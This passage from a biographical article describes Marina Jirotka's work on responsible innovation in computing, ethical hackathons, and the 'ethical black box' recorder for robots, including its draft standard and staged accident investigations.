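Eden and colleagues recommended that computer scientists try methods already in use elsewhere. One is "stage-gating", in which a project pauses at set points while an independent panel reviews its purposes and likely effects and advises the funder whether to continue or change course. Another gives researchers a set of prompts during their daily work, so that they can adjust the project as they go. A third examines institutions rather than individuals, which may make people less defensive. For example, a chip designer who thinks toxic waste is the manufacturer's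 responsibility might discuss the industry's supply chain more freely than his own conduct.

The team also suggested dropping some of the moral language. Engineers who dislike talk of "responsibility" may be happy to work on a "problem space". When designing for privacy, for example, engineers imagine how somebody could misuse a system and then look for a technical remedy, such as collecting less data. Requirements engineers already used workshops and scenarios, and the team proposed using them earlier, to discuss whether and why to do the research at all.

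Under EPSRC's own framework, AREA, researchers should anticipate possible outcomes, reflect on their motives and methods, engage with the people concerned, and act on what they learn. EPSRC adapted the framework from work by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. The FRRIICT team then extended it for computing as AREA Plus, which applied each of the four steps to a project's process, product, purpose and people, the "4 Ps", giving a grid of sixteen boxes with questions in each.

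In *Responsible innovation*, an article for the computing society BCS, Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues used the case of an engineer building an emotionally aware robot to help frail older people stay in their homes. The engineer can make the robot safe but is uneasy about letting relatives direct it remotely, and about a society that leaves care to machines. Using the grid, the engineer might start with anticipation, asking whether the product is socially desirable. Reflection means considering who is affected, which here includes care workers as well as the older person. Engagement means consulting those people, and the engineer might learn that the older person wants to be able to refuse a relative's command. The engineer can act on that only if the project has enough time and money left to change the design.

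The questions have no set answers. This is the framework's strength but also its weakness, because a researcher who wants to treat the sixteen boxes as a checklist and carry on as before can probably do so. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, the team's later account of the project, accepts that people in a democracy disagree about what is desirable, that organisations can misuse consultation, and that no framework will remove conflicts of interest. The team hoped that the arguments would at least be better informed.

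The project also produced an online collection of guidance and case studies. This work continued in ORBIT, which trains people in universities and industry in responsible innovation. Jirotka became its co-director. ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* (2018) keeps the grid and adds practical prompts to its questions. For example, it lists energy use and materials under the question about sustainability.

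### Ethical hackathons

During FRRIICT, Jirotka and her team came up with the idea of an "ethical hackathon", at which people from different disciplines treat an ethical issue as a design problem. At an ordinary hackathon, teams of programmers build something in a day or a weekend and show it to judges.

An invented example shows how one might run:

1. The organisers set a task with an ethical difficulty built in, such as designing a robot that reminds older people to take their medicine and reports to their families.
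2. They form mixed teams, each with perhaps a programmer, a law student and somebody who has worked in care.
3. Each team lists the people whom the robot could affect, including vulnerable users and visitors who never agreed to its camera.
4. The team sketches a design, checks it against the list and changes it. It might let the older person see every report before the family does.
5. The team presents the design and the reasons for it, and the judges consider both.

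The format suits the interview findings because it puts the question to people who say nobody has asked them. It is also brief, and participants do not face the consequences of their decisions as the staff of a real project do. Jirotka's group tried it during UnBias, a later project, and has used it to train doctoral students at Oxford. A version in Zimbabwe, called LabHack, dealt with the shortage of resources for science and engineering.

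### Social media and algorithms

Digital Wildfire examined how harmful content spreads on social media. The team also set up youth panels and competitions on subjects such as bias in algorithms and how to be a good digital citizen. Young people gave their views in discussion or through artwork, and the team used the entries to work out how to support them online, according to St Cross College. Competition entrants are not a representative sample of young people, so the entries are better as a source of ideas than as a measure of opinion. The project's policy work was highly commended in Oxford's innovation awards in 2020.

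UnBias and ReEnTrust, both funded by EPSRC, focused less on what people post than on the algorithms that determine what they see. *Helena Webb*, a University of Nottingham profile of a sociologist who worked on all three projects, describes UnBias as a study of users' experience of algorithm-driven platforms. ReEnTrust looked for ways to help users trust such algorithms. This aim is delicate because users should trust an algorithm only if it is trustworthy. The question of when trust is justified had also arisen with the radiologists and their marking program.

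ReEnTrust also gave Jirotka's colleagues a chance to apply responsible innovation to their own work. *Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application*, published in 2023 by Jun Zhao, Menisha Patel and nine co-authors, including Jirotka, is a case study of doing so in a cross-disciplinary project. The FRRIICT team had expected difficulties in such work, warning that specialists from different disciplines use different language and that it is hard to establish who is responsible for a result when many people each do part of the job.

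Another project, PARIS-DE, applies responsible innovation to the environmental harm caused by the digital economy. Its researchers are designing a digital framework and toolbox with the people who would use them. Jirotka is one of its principal investigators and, with Gordon Blair, leads efforts to share its findings with companies, professional bodies and policymakers. She also directs Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute, an interdisciplinary centre whose subjects include robotics and AI. Her other recent work includes the robotics projects RoboTIPS and RAILS, and research on how digital risks affect adolescents' mental health.

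### The research group

Much of this work took place in Oxford's Human Centred Computing group. An undated profile on The Conversation describes Jirotka as the group's leader. It probably dates from about 2014, because it calls her a professor and treats FRRIICT as current. It is not clear when she began leading the group. Webb joined as a senior researcher in 2014 and stayed until 2021, when she moved to Nottingham. While at Oxford, Webb helped to teach courses on requirements and on responsible innovation, and co-supervised four doctoral students.

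The group has since widened its interests. The University of Oxford's *Human Centred Computing* lists children's privacy, the attention economy and new ways for people to control their data, alongside responsible innovation. The group's own website lists no head and directs applicants to any of its faculty principal investigators, so its senior academics may now share the leadership.

### Advice to Parliament

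Jirotka was specialist adviser to the House of Lords Communications Committee for its inquiry into children and the internet. A specialist adviser helps members choose questions for witnesses and make sense of the answers. The members, not the adviser, decide the inquiry's conclusions and recommendations.

Through Digital Wildfire, Jirotka also gave evidence to the Lords committee on artificial intelligence and to the all-party parliamentary group on the same subject. All-party groups are informal and have no official powers, but they bring interested members of both Houses together with outside experts. She has sat on the steering committee of another all-party group, on data analytics. She also joined the working group for IEEE P7000, an engineering standard that sets out how designers should deal with ethical concerns while developing a system.

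## Recording what robots do so that accidents can be investigated

### A flight recorder for robots

In July 2017 Jirotka and Alan Winfield presented *The case for an ethical black box* at a robotics conference at the University of Surrey, where she had started her first research post thirty years earlier. Winfield is a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England and works at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. They proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators would need such a record to find out why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. Winfield told the Guardian that with no log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened", and Futurism repeated the remark in *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"*.

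Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) explained in *Robot Accident Investigation* that they called the box ethical because it would be unethical not to have one. The name can mislead, because the box makes no ethical judgements.

Winfield and Jirotka (2018) explained in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* why they took aviation as the model. People trust airliners partly because engineers design them well and regulators certify them strictly, but also because they know investigators will examine any crash thoroughly and in public. This gives people a sense of closure, so a crash does not put them off flying for good. Winfield and Jirotka expected investigations of robot accidents to help preserve trust in robots in the same way.

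The question became more pressing in March 2018, when an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Some residents later attacked self-driving cars in Phoenix. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues discussed these events in 2019 in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*. They treated aviation as a starting point but did not assume that all its procedures would transfer. An airliner has a trained crew, while the user of a social robot (one that interacts with people in ordinary settings) may be a child or a frail older person. Britain has also had an air accident investigator since 1915 but had no equivalent for social robots, so after an accident at home a family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill.

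### What the box records

In 2022 Jirotka, Winfield and two colleagues published a first draft of a technical standard. They had already tested versions of the box on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) says the box can be a separate device or a piece of software. It receives data from the robot's sensors, from its motors and other moving parts, and from the program that selects its actions. The box sends nothing back, so it cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

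Each log has one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, each with a date and time. When the storage is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest.

The entries are mostly plain text, with a four-letter label followed by a value. For example, "batL" is the battery level and "decC" is a decision, recorded as a code number and, optionally, a reason. The box stores sound clips and still pictures as long strings of characters. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera picture every ten. The box records events, such as a user's command, as they happen.

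The following invented log shows a care robot in the last seconds before an older woman falls in her hallway. It uses the draft's labels and suggested timings in simplified form.

| Time | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | actD 0, actV 0, irSe 5 | The robot is standing still with nothing near it |
| 14:02:10.6 | txtC "Bring my tea" | The woman gives a command |
| 14:02:10.7 | decC 0012 "user command" | The robot sets off for the kitchen |
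| 14:02:12.0 | actD 40, actV 40, irSe 5 | The wheels turn at the speed the controller requested |
| 14:02:14.0 | actD 40, actV 40, irSe 5 | The robot is still moving, with nothing near it |
| 14:02:15.0 | camF (picture) | The camera takes a still picture of the hallway |
| 14:02:16.0 | actD 40, actV 11, irSe 240, tchS 1 | Something is pressing on the bumper and slowing the wheels |
| 14:02:16.1 | decC 0007 "obstacle detected" | The robot decides to stop |
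| 14:02:18.0 | actD 0, actV 0, irSe 240, tchS 1 | The robot is standing still and touching something |

An investigator could tell from the log that the robot had nothing near it at 14:02:14, was touching something two seconds later, and decided to stop only after that. But they could not tell whether the robot ran into the woman or she fell onto it, because a fall can begin and end between two readings. The picture might help if it showed her. Flight recorders take readings several times a second, and a robot that moves among frail people probably needs to record at closer to that rate.

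The draft also makes everything in the robot data records optional, including the robot's decisions, apart from times and housekeeping fields. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the standard and still produce a log nearly useless to an investigator.

The draft has no rule on who may read the log and does not require encryption. Each record ends with a checksum, a number computed from its contents. This would reveal accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because the draft specifies a simple type of checksum that anyone who altered a record could recompute. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield acknowledged that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and their format. He invited comments and promised to extend it.

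### RoboTIPS

EPSRC funded this work through RoboTIPS, an Established Career Fellowship awarded to Jirotka (grant EP/S005099/1). According to its *project information*, RoboTIPS ran from March 2019 to February 2024, with Winfield as co-investigator. The team included Helena Webb and Pericle Salvini at Oxford, Katie Winkle and Anouk van Maris in Bristol, and Carl Macrae, an accident investigation specialist at Nottingham University Business School. The fellowship also funded a doctoral student, Daniel Omeiza, who worked on how self-driving cars could explain their actions.

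The team wanted to develop the box and a procedure for using it. They also hoped that investigations would stop individual accidents from turning people against social robots in general. This hope is reasonable if the robots are mostly safe, but if they are not, a good investigation ought to make people trust them less.

The team first worked through a hypothetical investigation in its 2020 framework. A woman called Rose, who lives with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot is supposed to call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, among others. They learn from the log that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in Rose's flat, and that some of its own sensors were producing faulty data. The cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant,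 as the retirement complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged those sensors.

The investigators then use why-because analysis to draw a graph of causes. They count one fact as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The graph shows that the robot did not cause Rose's fall but did fail to raise the alarm. Rose had also forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked anyway because it depended on the same hub. The log could reveal the faulty data but not the disinfectant, which shows why investigators need witnesses as well as a log. The story is fictional, so it cannot show that the method works in practice.

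### The staged accidents

The team next tested the procedure with real robots. RoboTIPS (2025) lists a rehearsal in April 2022 and a full event that July, both with a humanoid robot called Pepper playing a care robot. Five volunteers acted out the July accident, and two investigators examined the scene, the witnesses and the log. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident.

At an event in Oxford in June 2023, the team staged an investigation into the case of a girl who had become too attached to a robotic dog and was then distressed when a software virus changed its behaviour. They did not act out the harm to the girl, partly for ethical reasons. The investigators again found the cause.

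The best-documented case is a simulated accident that took place in Bristol in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the accident, which involves a powered suit, made by Tribonix, that helps the wearer bend and lift their arms. In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the suit to put heavy boxes on high shelves while his colleague Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and carries on without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious.

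Volunteers played Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic. Appolinaire Etoundi, who co-wrote the paper, played the manufacturer's expert. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot in advance, so that he would not be frightened or hurt. The others knew their own roles and improvised their lines. The organisers paused the action at the moment of the accident and helped Paul into position on the floor. The two investigators, Macrae and Jack Hughes, arrived afterwards and knew only what type of robot was involved.

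The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log, which held twelve values for each second. Mike said that Paul had used the suit's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which supported Paul's account. However, a real fault that day had kept data from the suit's muscle sensors out of the log, so they could not be confident.

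The witnesses also disagreed about the box. Paul said that the suit had stopped responding and had kept him from protecting his face. The manager thought that Paul was upset after the scuffle and might have made a wrong movement. In the log, every value dropped to zero at the time of the accident, and the investigators concluded that the suit had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it on purpose. Without the log, the investigators would have had to choose between Paul's account and his manager's. They recommended that the suit should not lock under load when its power fails, and that co-workers should keep a minimum distance from the wearer.

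Winfield and colleagues called the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. This claim seems too strong, because the debriefing showed that zeros could also mean the recorder had failed. The paper therefore recommends adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is on and working.

The investigators also found the log hard to interpret and wanted software that could plot or replay it. They thought they should have read it before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they also worried that an investigator who starts with the log may stop listening to the witnesses, because a log looks authoritative even though it records only part of what happened.

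The exercise was a limited test. A real investigation would have a larger team and last weeks or months. The witnesses had no jobs or compensation at stake, and the manufacturer, which might worry about a lawsuit after a real injury, was helping to run the event. Macrae had also co-written the 2020 framework, so he was not an outsider to the method. Most importantly, no second team investigated the same accident without the log. That comparison would have been the best way to measure how much the log helped.

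### Objections

A log may contain everything a robot sensed and did without explaining why it did it. Many robots use neural networks, which learn from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. In 2018 Winfield and Jirotka accepted that it was more or less impossible to find out why such a network had made a decision. They claimed only that an ethical black box would make the reasons much easier to discover, without guaranteeing it. They also pointed out that designers could avoid the problem by not using neural networks, but few manufacturers are likely to give up abilities that depend on learning.

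A partial solution would be to feed the recorded data back into the same network, vary the data, and see what changes the decision. To do this, investigators would need the exact software version and fairly complete data. The draft standard makes the version number optional, and one picture every ten seconds is unlikely to be enough.

Accidents involving robots that keep learning are even harder to investigate, because the software may have changed by the time investigators arrive. RAILS, a project Jirotka has worked on, studies what happens to responsibility when autonomous systems, or the places where they operate, change over long periods. Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute leads it, with partners at University College London, York and Leeds, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*. In 2023 Jirotka and colleagues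 published a comparison of human involvement in automated decisions in aviation, social care and road vehicles.

Privacy is a more immediate objection. The box in a care robot could record sound and pictures in someone's home, including those of visitors who never agreed to it. Overwriting limits how far back the log goes. European rules reserve the information from major air accident investigations for improving safety. A similar rule could restrict how the log is used, but the draft doesn't include one. Privacy remains an issue even in aviation. In *Install Crash-Resistant Recorders and Establish Flight Data Monitoring Programs*, the NTSB, the American accident investigator, complains that the aviation regulator had not required video recorders in cockpits. The regulator cited privacy, security and cost among its reasons.

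Manufacturers may also see little reason to pay for a device that could provide evidence against them. Winfield and colleagues replied in 2022 that the box would help developers find faults and improve their robots, and that a free, open standard would make it easier to build. In an undated Capgemini interview, *The need for responsible autonomous systems*, Jirotka similarly described meaningful transparency as a principle of good business as well as good design. But a company could get most of these benefits from a private log. The 2018 paper has a better answer, which is that regulators can make a standard compulsory and governments can refuse to buy products that do not meet it.

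### Adoption

Grieman (2022), an Oxford researcher, wrote in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents* that the aim was for the box to become standard in robots of every make. On 9 February, probably in 2023, the team took the draft to politicians at a parliamentary roundtable hosted by the all-party group on data analytics.

It is unclear whether any manufacturer, regulator or standards body had adopted the ethical black box by late 2026. *AUDITA*, a paper from August 2026, cites it as an argument for flight recorders in robots and presents its own system as a successor. AUDITA is for groups of AI agents that act for different people or organisations, and is meant to help establish who was responsible for an accident and to what extent, as courts and insurers require. Jirotka and her colleagues also wanted accountability, but they modelled their investigations on aviation, which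 keeps learning from accidents separate from assigning blame.

Recorders are further along in road vehicles than in other robots. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reports that a United Nations working party had proposed rules for recorders in automated vehicles. Car recorders are older than Jirotka's proposal and have had an engineering standard since 2004, so the proposed rules are not evidence of her influence.

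### Jirotka on artificial intelligence

Jirotka's best-known remarks on AI come from two undated Oxford profiles. The one by Whitebloom is probably from the early 2020s, since it says she had been at the university for some 30 years. In it she said that robots were a long way from taking over the world, and she was more concerned about the technology industry, which she described as "all about running fast and breaking things". AI has advanced considerably since then, and she may no longer say the same about robots.

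Jirotka said in the University of Oxford's women in AI series that a "commercial drive" leads companies to release systems too early, and that people need to understand the implications "before letting them loose". She also stressed that the black box is "not the arbiter of truth", because human investigators still have to interpret what it records.

In the same profile she called AI a tool, like a hammer that can kill someone or help to build a beautiful house. The comparison puts the responsibility on people, as she wants, but it does not fit social robots very well. In 2019 she, Webb and colleagues described such a robot as a "social agent" that makes decisions with social consequences. The argument for a recorder is that the robot's users and makers may not know why it made those decisions.
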